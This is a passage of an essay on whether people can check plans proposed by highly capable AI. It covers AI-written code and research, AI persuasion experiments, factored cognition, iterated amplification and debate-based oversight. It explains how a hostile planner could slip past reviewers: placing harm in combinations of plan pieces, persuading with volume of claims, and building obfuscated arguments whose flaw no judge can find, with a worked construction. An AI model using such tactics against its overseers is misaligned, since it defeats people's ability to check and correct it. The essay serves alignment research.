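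The new version broke at least 19 things that used to work, which the team has since fixed. One of these faults came from a line that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust and does necessary work inside a safety check. Zig runs such checks in every version of a program, but the Rust command that Claude used removes them, along with any work inside them, from the version that users get. The developers' own version therefore still worked. A person comparing the two lines would probably have approved the translation, and the AI reviewers and the tests also missed the fault.

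This is a good result for a million lines, and Sumner also lists 128 old bugs that the new version fixes. However, he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he can count only the faults that people have found. Some outside evidence supports his statement that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had been running on the Rust version since June, apparently with few users noticing. Willison (2026), a programmer, looked inside his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number newer than any official release.

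Sumner had advantages that few people checking a plan would have. He could check the new Bun's behavior against the old one's, and he already had tests from years of use. He could also understand any line he chose to read. A plan to do something for the first time has no older version to compare it with.

### Research judged by people who knew the question

Research has no such test suite, so someone has to judge it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and further credit for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

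The reviewers confidently rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. For one paper, the agent studied how to build a detector that warns when a model's incoming data no longer resembles its training data. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, found its methods bizarre and thought its traits seemed hand-picked. A run with a different AI system on one of the questions failed in similar ways.

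So experts can find serious faults in AI research, but these experts were unusually well prepared. They could do the work themselves and had already done it, and they spent days on each review. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have favoured their own approach to the question. The agents' honesty made the reviewers' job easier. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no significant attempt to hide or misreport results, and the agents dropped their more exciting claims when experiments contradicted them.

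The two rejections look correct, but both papers were bad, so the experiment could not show whether the reviewers would also have recognised a good one. The same limit applies to the AI reviewer that each agent consulted on its drafts. It made many of the criticisms that the experts later made, but it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, which is also what a reviewer that rejects everything would do.

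Ordinary reviewing of human research is much less reliable than this. Kirgis and colleagues describe how, in 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated, even though the reviewers were supposed to know the subjects. If alignment research done by AI has to pass such a review, one committee's approval will be weak evidence that the research is sound.

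### The planner's own explanation

Reviewers who cannot work through everything look for signs of quality, such as clear writing. Kostakos argues in *Ignore the Writing* (2026) that clear writing is no longer much evidence of quality, because anyone can now get competent academic prose from an AI without doing the research, and that reviewers should mostly ignore it. The agents' papers in Kirgis's experiment do not quite fit his argument, since their prose was dense and confusing even after the researchers asked for a clearer version. In that case, bad writing still came with bad research. But better writing would not have improved the research and might have made its faults less obvious.

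A planner could also talk with its reviewers and answer their questions. The best evidence about what might happen then comes from research on political persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

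The AI moved people's ratings 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours each. It moved ratings 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a canvasser.

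The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more material. It answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. A conversation with it contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12, and its advantage over the debaters disappeared, although by then the debaters had also been coached against it. A reviewer could therefore require a planner to give short, slow answers, but it would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater.

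The number of false claims a speaker made had almost no relation to whether listeners felt that the speaker had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. If people judge a plan by whether its explanation convinces them, they may learn very little about whether the explanation is true.

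These listeners were not really checking anything, though. Nobody had asked them to look for errors or paid them to find any, and many political questions have no agreed answer. An engineer with a week and a laboratory would do better. The AI's persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later. A long pause before approving a plan might therefore help, if rivals allowed one, but people may forget good arguments as easily as bad ones.

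Reviewers could use the planner's explanation only as a list of claims to test. This is slower, and it fails for claims they can't test, but it makes the planner's eloquence matter much less.

### Chips that nobody can explain

Some AI designs come with no explanation for engineers to question. Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in a team led by Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton, used AI to design parts of radio chips, such as the metal shapes that filter, split or transmit a signal. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design* describes the work. A person usually starts from a known shape and adjusts it. According to MathWorks, the team's neural network takes a picture of any flat shape and predicts how it will transmit and scatter signals at different frequencies. A computer can then try a great many shapes and keep those with the best predicted results. Live Science's *AI-designed chips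 are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that this took hours instead of weeks.

The winning shapes look random. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better", Sengupta told The Engineer. His team had a standard chip factory make some of them anyway, and they worked.

The engineers could state in numbers what the chip was supposed to do, such as how strong the signal should be at each frequency. They could measure a chip and compare the results, repeat the test with another chip, and throw away any that failed. They also knew the physics, unlike the thirteenth-century craftsman with the air conditioner. They did not know why this shape worked better than a more familiar one, but they did not need to know that to make the measurement. Mathematicians are in a similar position when a computer has checked every step of an AI-written proof that they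 find hard to follow.

Measurements can still miss things that nobody thought to measure. A chip that also emitted a signal outside the tested frequencies could pass and then interfere with another device. Engineers can reduce this risk with tests based on experience with other radio equipment. They would have no such experience with Yudkowsky's GPU-burning machines, so the example of a strange antenna only partly answers him.

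### Ideas that people can learn

People can sometimes learn what the AI has learned, so they do not have to rely on measurements alone. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), researchers searched for new chess ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself to play far better than any person. They used positions that illustrated these ideas to teach four top grandmasters, who all got better at solving such positions. The researchers concluded that AlphaZero probably contains chess knowledge that people lack, but that people can learn it.

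People learned to use chess ideas from AlphaZero that they could not have produced themselves, since nobody had known them. This is direct evidence against the strongest reading of Yudkowsky's claim about missing facts. Chess programs have become stronger since, but AlphaZero was already much stronger than the players who learned from it, so the result does not depend on the AI being weak.

This result comes from only four players, however, and they were among the people best able to learn anything new about chess. They learned some of AlphaZero's ideas, which is a long way from being able to check its play. A grandmaster who has learned a new idea about when to give up a piece may still be unable to tell whether AlphaZero is right to give one up in a complicated position.

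How the researchers got the ideas matters as much as the players' success. Schut and colleagues extracted them from AlphaZero's internal workings. AlphaZero did not explain itself in words, and nobody had trained it to please a reader. The players therefore did not face the danger that Hackenburg's experiments suggest, which arises when the speaker that knows more also chooses what to say. People would face that danger if an AI planner wrote the material that taught them to understand its plans.

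### What a one-time plan would lack

Checking worked best where people could repeat a test. They could measure a second chip or run Bun's tests again after every change. Repetition also lets people find out how far they can trust an AI. Suppose it makes a serious mistake on a fraction *q* of some kind of task. The chance that *n* tasks in a row contain no mistake is

(1 − *q*)^*n*,

which falls to about 5 per cent when *n* is 3/*q*. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends roughly that many clean audits before anyone stops reviewing a kind of task, with *q* set to the highest error rate they can accept. To accept 1 mistake in 100, they would need about 300 clean audits.

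Nobody can run repeated trials of a whole pivotal act. Showing that the planner meets even Yudkowsky's lenient standard, a less than 50% chance of disaster, would take five trials without one, and the first trial would be the act itself. People could still audit the planner on hundreds of smaller jobs, but those audits help only if the planner behaves the same way when the stakes are real.

Errors in a one-time plan would also be irreversible, by definition. Several of the successes depended on being able to undo errors. Sumner's team could repair the 19 faults that had got past the tests, and the company that He and colleagues studied could let a third of its changes through without human review because it could reverse any of them. Neither had a check reliable enough for a situation in which a mistake would kill everyone.

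The condition that a one-time plan could most easily meet is that its ideas can be taught. People might learn an unfamiliar law of nature before the act, as the craftsman could with his fire piston. But they could learn this way only about ideas that work on a small scale, and someone would have to make sure that the lesson left nothing out.

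## Can a plan be checked one piece at a time?

A thousand reviewers who read a page each may be able to check a plan that is too long for one reviewer. This is called decomposition, which means splitting a judgement that is too large for one person into smaller ones that a person can make. It suits plans that are merely long, like Deep Blue's search tree, but works less well when a plan depends on an unfamiliar idea or when the danger lies in how the parts work together.

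### How the splitting works

Suppose an AI proposes a plan for rebuilding a city's water supply, and the mayor has to decide whether the plan could poison anyone. She can't answer that herself, so she splits it into smaller questions. Is the new disinfectant safe to drink at the proposed dose? What metal are the old pipes? What happens if a pump fails? She gives each question to a different person, along with the few relevant pages. Anyone whose question is still too big splits it again. When the questions are small enough, people answer them and send the answers back to whoever asked, who combines them to answer their own question.

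Factored cognition is the idea that people could do most difficult thinking in this way, with each worker seeing a small part of the problem for a short time. Some or all of the workers could be AI systems. Each worker sees so little because a method that needs somebody to read everything would be useless for a plan that nobody can read. Limiting what each worker sees also lets an auditor check a small answer by looking at exactly what the worker saw.

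Christiano's model of the process is called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person gets a question and a little time to think, and may put further questions to copies of themselves, who may consult more copies, and so on. If everyone asks *n* questions and there are *d* levels below the top, the tree contains

1 + *n* + *n*² + … + *n*^*d*

people. With ten questions each and six levels, that is 1,111,111 people. If each works for an hour, they put in about 550 working years between them, although nobody has thought about anything for longer than an hour. The mayor's copies could go through every valve in the city this way.

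Nobody can copy a mayor, so HCH only describes an ideal. Iterated amplification is Christiano's proposal for training an AI to approach it. Let *H* be a person and *A*₀ a weak AI that people already trust. In the amplification step, the person splits a question and gives the parts to many copies of *A*₀, which is slow but produces better answers than *A*₀ could give alone. In the distillation step, developers train a new AI, *A*₁, to give those better answers directly. Then they repeat both steps:

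*A*ₖ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(*H*, *A*ₖ)).

In the water example, *A*₀ might be able to check one pipe against a catalogue. A person with many copies of it could judge a pumping station, and *A*₁ would learn to judge a station by itself. A person with copies of *A*₁ could then judge a district, and so on up to the city. The person never has to supervise an AI much more capable than the assistants they already have. This is safe only if every round preserves whatever made *A*₀ trustworthy.

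### Marking the steps instead of the answer

Developers can also use small judgements to train the planner itself. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. A teacher who marks only the answer gives full credit, but one who marks each step sees that the method fails on almost every other fraction. Similarly, feedback on results rewards an AI for whatever produced a good outcome, including tricks that nobody noticed, while feedback on its reasoning rewards steps that people recognise as sound.

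The difference matters for plans because nobody can judge a plan's result until someone has carried it out. Ought, a non-profit that worked on factored cognition, argued for step-by-step feedback in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). Ought thought the worst danger came from an AI that could hide extensive knowledge, such as a whole branch of science that people can't follow. An AI with little computing time and memory for each step would be less able to hide such knowledge.

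Step-by-step feedback still depends on the judgment of the people who give it. If they approve steps that only look sound, the AI will learn to produce such steps, much as models trained by Wen and colleagues learned to write convincing wrong answers. The written steps may also have little to do with how the AI arrived at its plan. And people may reject a correct but unfamiliar step, so the method makes plans easier to check but keeps the AI from using some of its ability.

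### Trials with people and books

Ought first tried factored cognition on people. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020), by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes one trial in which people took turns at mathematical programming puzzles. Each person worked for a few minutes, wrote their thoughts in a shared document and passed it on. According to one participant, people spent their turns catching up and repeated each other's work, until somebody ignored the document and solved the whole puzzle alone.

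The relay is weak evidence about checking, because the players had to find solutions instead of judging them, and they worked in a line instead of a tree. They also had no time to develop good habits for passing on work. Before the relay, Shah predicted that ten-minute turns would be far too short for the harder puzzles, and he later said he would have been much more hopeful about half-hour turns.

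Ought also tested checking directly by splitting the evaluation of an expert's work into parts. In *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Evans (2020) reported that participants could tell some bad arguments from good ones by finding an implausible step. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. Evans expected larger trees, more kinds of evidence and better instructions to help. The disagreement is still discouraging for checking a plan with a thousand steps, because the method relies on the small questions being easy.

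OpenAI applied decomposition to much longer texts in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging over 100,000 words, although the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. A simple program cut each book into chunks. The model summarised every chunk, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary was left. People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing the better of two. They checked each summary only against the text the model had been given. Each judgement would have cost more than fifty times as much if people had had to read the whole book first.

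Wu and colleagues tested the result on the 40 most popular books of 2020, paying two people to read each book, write a summary and rate the other summaries. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15 per cent scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got the same scores. On average the model did much worse than people, and its summaries often read like lists of events. Summaries of whole books scored well below summaries of individual pieces, because errors from each level carried over into the next.

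Some of the errors came from splitting the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried that summaries would miss details that matter only later, as in a mystery, and themes built from hints that are each too small to include in a chapter summary. Summaries of a plan could omit a danger in the same way. If each level shortens the text five to ten times, three levels leave between one word in 125 and one in 1,000, and the person at the top never sees the rest.

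Current models can read a whole novel at once, so nobody needs to split one up to summarise it. The problem now is to decide when splitting a task helps people supervise a model more capable than they are.

### What the newer experiments found

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), with more than 420 people recruited online and 1,886 questions from nine sources. The AI, GPT-5-mini, scored 19 percentage points higher than the people on average. Xu and colleagues had it split each of the 191 questions it was least sure about into smaller tasks, nearly nine on average. It answered each task and rated its confidence. People took over the roughly one in five tasks where its confidence was low, and the AI combined the results into a final answer to each question.

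This helped where the smaller tasks were independent. Accuracy rose by 10 points on questions that required looking up facts, 25 points on questions about long passages, and 18 points on very hard academic questions. It fell by nearly 42 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough, since only about 15 of the 191 questions came from the science set. Over the whole collection, the best combination of split-up work and the AI's own answers scored 69.2 per cent, against 68.9 for the AI alone, a difference too small to be meaningful in a study of this size.

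Splitting made no difference on any of the three sets of questions about deception, which is the most important result for plan checking. People had to judge whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, but the model split up the subject of the conversation instead. If the conversation was about gardening, it produced small questions about gardening, and nobody was asked whether the AI giving the advice was behaving suspiciously. Each worker could have answered perfectly without helping the group answer the original question. The same could easily happen with a plan for a water supply if an AI divides it into pumps, pipes and chemicals, and nobody is asked whether the plan is meant to poison people.

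A better instruction might fix this failure, and Xu and colleagues suggest trying one. Their result also comes from people without special training and a single method of splitting. But *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), published five months later, still describes as open questions which tasks can be split usefully and how to keep the purpose of the check when they are split. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) also leaves open whether these methods work for research where it is hard to say what a right answer would look like. That includes much of the alignment research people hope to delegate.

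Another approach divides the work by expertise instead of by topic. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) describes a way to train AI on weaker judgements when no single expert can verify a whole answer. For example, a heart specialist who can't name a patient's disease may still know that it isn't a heart disease. Reviewers of a plan could rule out dangers in their own fields in the same way, but none of them would catch a danger that belongs to no existing field.

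### Honest workers and a bad result

Yudkowsky wrote down his objections to amplification in 2018, and MIRI published them with Christiano's answers inserted. His main objection is that a system made of trustworthy parts isn't necessarily trustworthy. He borrows an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which an English speaker sits in a room and follows written rules for replying to Chinese messages. The replies are in excellent Chinese, but the person doesn't understand them. Yudkowsky points out that this person couldn't use the room to order a meal they liked. Similarly, he argues, a good person who follows steps without understanding them has little influence over whether the result is good.

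Christiano accepted that honest workers could together carry out a harmful process. His case for amplification starts from the view that AI systems become dangerous when something in them searches for results that people don't want. He hopes to begin with weak systems that contain no such search, combine them in ways that add ability but not that kind of search, and repeat. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far difficult thinking can be split up, and he hoped to settle this by finding and trying simple tasks on which they expected different results.

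Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a mathematical technique for training neural networks. He imagined workers who start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day, but stop existing when the day ends. He could not see how any number of them would invent a technique that requires calculus unless they were blindly running a program that understood it for them. This is like giving the thirteenth-century craftsman a million copies of himself, each with one day to work. The craftsman could learn the missing physics in a workshop, but each new copy would have to learn it again from notes, and the relay players found that this takes up much of a short turn. Christiano replied that even people with little time would eventually reach good enough answers, and that he expected to manage tasks that seemed harder to him than this one.

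Reviewing a plan demands less of the tree than inventing one, because the people in it only have to judge what the planner has already written. But they can't judge a piece that uses an idea none of them has time to learn. An AI trained by amplification might learn the idea gradually over many rounds, but people would then be relying on the training to have kept the AI honest.

Christiano compared amplification to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. AlphaGo searched ahead from a position, trained itself to reach the same conclusions without the search, and then searched again from a stronger starting point. Yudkowsky answered that the rules of Go determine who has won, so every round of training is measured against a fixed standard. The reviewers in a tree can use only their own judgment to decide whether they are getting better at evaluating plans.

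Yudkowsky also gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anybody can run it and confirm that it works, but no number of solved cubes would reveal whether it also uses the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals. He calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. It is easy to check that something does X but hard to check that it does nothing else. If workers were perfect imitations of a trustworthy person, they would have no reason to add the signals. But he thinks an AI able to imitate people that well would already have to be dangerously capable, and that an imitation that merely seems human could hide anything a human can't detect.

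Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was not plausible. He proposed giving a more capable overseer enough access to the planner's thinking to see the purpose of each action, and searching separately for situations in which the planner would behave badly. He called both problems hard, and said he would be largely convinced that his own approach was doomed if Yudkowsky could show that either was impossible. Checking a plan in pieces therefore relies on access to the planner's thinking, at least when the planner might be hostile.

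### Delegating to delegates

Wentworth argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that people delegate badly because they don't know what to pay attention to, and that HCH "adds recursion" to this difficulty. His objection applies even when the planner isn't hostile and the ideas are familiar. The mayor asks the wrong question, the engineer who receives it leaves something out when he splits it, and similar errors occur at each level below. If each level passes on what matters 95 per cent of the time, ten levels in a row will do so only about 60 per cent of the time.

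Wentworth has also argued that a tree of honest workers can select for bad answers. Suppose a worker near the bottom ignores the question and instead sends up a gripping argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument persuades the next person, they pass it up. A very large tree will contain many such messages, and those that reach the top will be the most persuasive, whether or not they are true. Hackenburg's listeners could hardly tell accurate speakers from inaccurate ones, so they would have stopped few of the false messages.

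Shah thought that Wentworth was relying too much on the failings of human offices. Copies of one AI have no rival departments, he argued, and developers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy, whereas an ordinary organisation has to train each employee separately. He was fairly confident that a group of copies of himself would do much better than he could alone, if they had time to get used to working together. Wentworth agreed about small teams and about the advantage of teaching every copy at once. But he had worked in start-ups of about twenty people who shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He thought good ways of dividing a problem were rare, and that larger organisations usually made matters worse.

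An engineer in the same discussion gave a reason why they are rare. In his teams of ten, everyone had to keep explaining their part to everyone else, because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be a different algorithm. He thought replacing the ten with a hundred people, each working a tenth of the time, would ruin the project.

### A thousand pieces

The arithmetic depends on whether the pieces affect one another. Suppose a plan has 1,000 pieces and reviewers judge each one correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, independently. They judge all of them correctly with probability

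0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

That is less alarming than it looks, because the reviewers make one mistake on average, and it will probably be a false alarm about a harmless piece, which somebody can look at again. If exactly one piece is harmful, they catch it 99.9 per cent of the time. If two independent reviewers judge every piece, the chance that both are wrong about a given piece is one in a million, and there is a 99.9 per cent chance that they are never both wrong about the same piece. Two copies of the same AI would not be independent, though, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

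Harm that arises from a combination is a much bigger problem. In 2000 Washington, D.C., changed the disinfectant in its drinking water from chlorine to chloramine, which leaves fewer harmful by-products. Other cities already used chloramine safely. Washington's old lead pipes had been tolerable too, because chlorine had kept a hard crust inside them that barely dissolved. With chloramine the crust broke down, and lead got into people's water. A reviewer who read only about the disinfectant or only about the pipes could have approved the change.

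To catch every harmful pair among 1,000 pieces, somebody has to consider

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

pairs. There are also about 166 million groups of three. At a minute each, one person would need about four working years for the pairs and nearly 1,400 for the triples. If reviewers were still wrong once in a thousand judgements, they would make about 500 mistakes about pairs and 166,000 about triples. An adversarial planner that knows people will check the pieces separately has every reason to put the harm in a combination.

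*My decomposition of the alignment problem* says that splitting a problem is attractive because its degrees of freedom then add instead of multiply. Ten choices with ten options each produce ten billion combinations, but if each choice can be made independently, there are only 100 options to check. Washington's choice of disinfectant could not be made independently, because the right answer depended on the pipes.

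Engineers therefore try to design things whose parts affect each other only in a few known ways. Suppose they arrange the 1,000 pieces into 50 units of 20, with each unit affecting the others only through one connection that people can inspect. Each unit contains 190 pairs, or 9,500 in all, and there are 1,225 pairs of units, so people have 10,725 pairs to consider instead of 499,500. The number of triples falls from 166 million to 76,600. Engineers can also test or replace one unit without redoing the rest. In household wiring, for example, the maker of a kettle needs to know the voltage at the socket but not what else is in the house, and a fuse stops a fault in the kettle from spreading.

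Some plans naturally divide into parts that people can check separately, such as vaccinating a thousand villages or translating a program one function at a time. People could ask a planner for plans like these and send back the others, but they would lose some good ones. For example, the strange metal shapes on the chips made by Sengupta's team work well but have no separate parts that a person could judge one at a time. People would also have to check that the parts of a plan really are independent. Most diagrams would have shown Washington's water treatment works and its pipes as separate parts, although the water connected them.

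A plan for a pivotal act probably can't be divided so neatly. Machines that burn every GPU would all affect the same economy, governments and frightened people within a short time, and nobody designed those to have few connections. Planners could build safeguards into the machines to stop a failure from spreading, but they couldn't add such safeguards to the society the machines act on.

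## Can other AI systems check the plan for us?

Even a plan that divides neatly may have more pieces than people have time to read. Christiano hopes that AI systems, which researchers call critics, will search the pieces for flaws, so that people only have to confirm what the critics find. A critic can also be mistaken or dishonest, so people may need a second AI to check its criticism, and a third to check the second's. Debate turns this exchange into a contest in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides between them.

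### One path through a million claims

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AIs each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One AI's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose an AI called Alice says the mayor's new water plan won't poison anyone, and another called Bob says it will. In her full argument, Alice supports her claim with two smaller claims, each of those with two more, and so on for twenty levels. The bottom level has 2^20, or 1,048,576, claims that the mayor could check in about a minute each, such as the claim that a certain valve shuts before a certain tank fills. Checking them all would take the mayor nearly nine years of full-time work.

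In the debate, Alice states only the top two claims, and Bob says which of them is false. Alice defends that claim by stating the two beneath it, and Bob chooses again. After twenty choices they reach a single small claim, which the mayor checks. If it is false, Bob wins. If the plan is safe and Alice's argument is sound, every claim is true and Bob loses whichever claims he chooses. If the plan is unsafe, at least one of the two claims must be false at every level, so if Bob knows which one, he can always lead the mayor to a false claim at the bottom. The mayor follows only twenty steps, but because a capable opponent chose them, the result is evidence about the whole tree.

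Bob can also object that two claims don't support the conclusion drawn from them. That would have helped in Washington, because a critic that has read the whole plan can point to the disinfectant and the pipes together.

Irving and colleagues proved that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any question in PSPACE (the class of problems that need only a reasonable amount of memory). The answer to a question *q* is yes exactly when

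there is an *x*₀ such that for every *x*₁ there is an *x*₂ … for which *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) accepts,

where *H* is the judge and the *x*'s are the debaters' statements in turn. A judge who only looks at one AI's answer and supporting evidence can settle just the questions in NP. The board game Go shows why the back-and-forth helps. A novice can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but can watch two champions play on from it and count the score at the end.

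The proof concerns ideal players and an ideal judge. With people, the method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They tested it only on a toy problem. The judge was a small neural network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image, and it was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random. Then two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest program won 88.9 per cent of the time. That fell to 74.4 per cent when the other program did not have to name a false digit in advance and could win through any mistake by the judge. So a planner should probably have to commit early to a prediction of what its plan will do.

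In the debate experiment by Irving and colleagues, the pixels shown to the judge were real, whichever program revealed them. Some facts about a world-scale plan can't be shown to a judge, because people could learn them only by carrying out the plan. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin is never shown, and the same is true of these facts. Debate doesn't supply the missing evidence, though a good critic could at least tell the person judging the plan that it is missing.

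Chance causes another problem. Suppose Alice's plan has twenty steps, each with an even chance of going well, and she predicts that all of them will. Bob can't point to an implausible step, yet the chance that all twenty go well is about one in a million. Irving and colleagues saw that their method for checking long simulations fails for this reason whenever the world contains chance events, as it does for any plan that matters.

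They also meant debate mainly as a way of training AIs. Once an AI has learned to give answers that survive attack, people can use its answers without holding a debate each time. For an AI that acts step by step, they proposed one debate per action during training. Machines hunting for GPUs would take far too many actions to hold a debate about each one, so people would have to rely on the AI to keep behaving as it had learned to.

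### A flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported what happened when people played the game, arguing about physics problems in front of judges who had passed a test of careful reasoning but knew little physics. Liars won by being vague or by changing what they said they had meant, and Barnes and Christiano found remedies for this. For example, an AI debater could question a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy would not know how the debate had continued, so it could not adjust its answers to fit. But they found no remedy for what they called an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither the judge nor the honest debater can find.

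In the mayor's debate, Bob knew where the flaw was. Suppose instead that he has studied hundreds of changes to water supplies and recognises this as the kind that ends with lead in the taps, but can't say exactly how. One of the 1,048,576 claims in Alice's argument is false, and she doesn't know which one either. Bob has to guess at every level, and if he guesses at random, he reaches the false claim about once in a million debates. In the rest, the mayor checks a true claim and Alice wins.

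The mayor can't just take Bob's word that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a good argument. Whether the long argument was sound or flawed, she would hear one AI call it sound and the other call it flawed, and the claim she checked would almost certainly be true.

It is surprisingly easy to build such an argument. Let *F* be the false conclusion that the plan poisons nobody. Alice picks some claim *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, for example that the pipes in the old town still have their protective crust. She then asserts both of these:

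*A*, and "if *A*, then *F*".

Exactly one of the two claims is false. If the crust is there, the second is false, because the plan poisons people anyway. If the crust is gone, the first is false. Neither debater knows which one is false, and together the claims imply *F*. Alice can defend each claim the same way, using a new uncertain claim, and after twenty rounds she has her million claims, only one of which is false.

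Barnes and Christiano also give an example from arithmetic. A quick test can show that a huge number has factors without finding any. Alice picks a dividing point and claims that the number has no factors below it and none above it. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't say which without making progress on a factoring problem that nobody can solve.

That argument looks suspicious, and a judge might learn to distrust its kind. The physics arguments did not look suspicious, and Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct one for every problem they had studied, though they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Honest arguments were no neater than dishonest ones. Two examples already contained around thirty claims with less than half the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure about a claim at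 the bottom for the honest side to win. A reader suggested holding a separate debate about whether an argument is of this sort. This would be difficult because Bob's reason for suspicion may be a feeling he has acquired from solving many problems, which he can't set out in steps.

If an AI recommends a plan because of its consequences, Barnes and Christiano wanted it to say what those consequences are. Debate might achieve this for things the AI worked out step by step. It works much less well for things the AI knows from seeing a great many cases, and if a planner were far more capable than people, it would presumably know a lot in that way.

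### Asking the critic for probabilities

One way to avoid the problem is to make Alice write out her whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, noticed that the 2018 proof lets the honest side do exponentially more work than any real AI could. They designed debates that an honest AI can win with a realistic amount of computing, even if the liar has exponentially more. Their method also covers AI systems whose behaviour involves chance. But the debaters have to write the argument out in full, in steps a person could judge, and even an honest AI may be unable to do this. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the version that people can judge may be far longer than the AI's own reasoning. If it needs the square of the number of steps, a million steps become a trillion.

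In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues keep the short debate but no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. She scores points if his later estimates contradict his earlier ones in the direction she predicted. When the debate reaches its last claim, the human judge decides whether it is true, and Alice scores points according to how far off Bob's last estimate was, again only if she predicted the direction.

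In the mayor's case, Bob first says that the plan is certainly unsafe. Alice states her two claims, and he says that exactly one is false, with an even chance for each. Whichever claim she pursues, he gives each of the two claims below it a one in four chance of being the false one, then one in eight at the next step, and so on. After twenty steps, he gives the last claim one chance in 1,048,576 of being false. The mayor finds that it is true, so Bob was wrong by only about a millionth, and his figures were consistent at every step. Alice scores almost nothing because she doesn't know any better than Bob where the flaw is.

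An honest Alice who knows the truth of every claim can still beat a Bob who casts unfair doubt on them. She follows his doubt downwards until either he drops it, which contradicts his earlier figures, or the judge finds that he was wrong. Points are worth more nearer the bottom, so she gains more when he is caught than she lost on the way.

This works well only if Alice's argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't become a large doubt about the whole. Suppose that each part has at most a chance *ε* of coming out wrong. The argument has stability *ρ* if

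the chance that the whole comes out wrong is at most *ρ* × *ε*.

A smaller *ρ* means a sturdier argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that in a debate with *d* levels, an honest Alice scores at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average, and that a suitable Bob can keep the score of an Alice who is always wrong close to zero.

For example, suppose every claim in a tree rests on ten others, six levels deep, so that the tree has a million end points. If a claim fails whenever any one of its ten supports fails, the doubts can add up, and *ρ* is 10. An honest Alice is then guaranteed only one ten-millionth of a point, which is too little for training to distinguish her from a liar. If every claim instead holds as long as at least six of its ten supports do, *ρ* is 2, because when all ten are true, at least five would have to fail together to overturn the claim. Alice is then guaranteed 1/128 of a point,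 which is enough for training to distinguish her from a liar.

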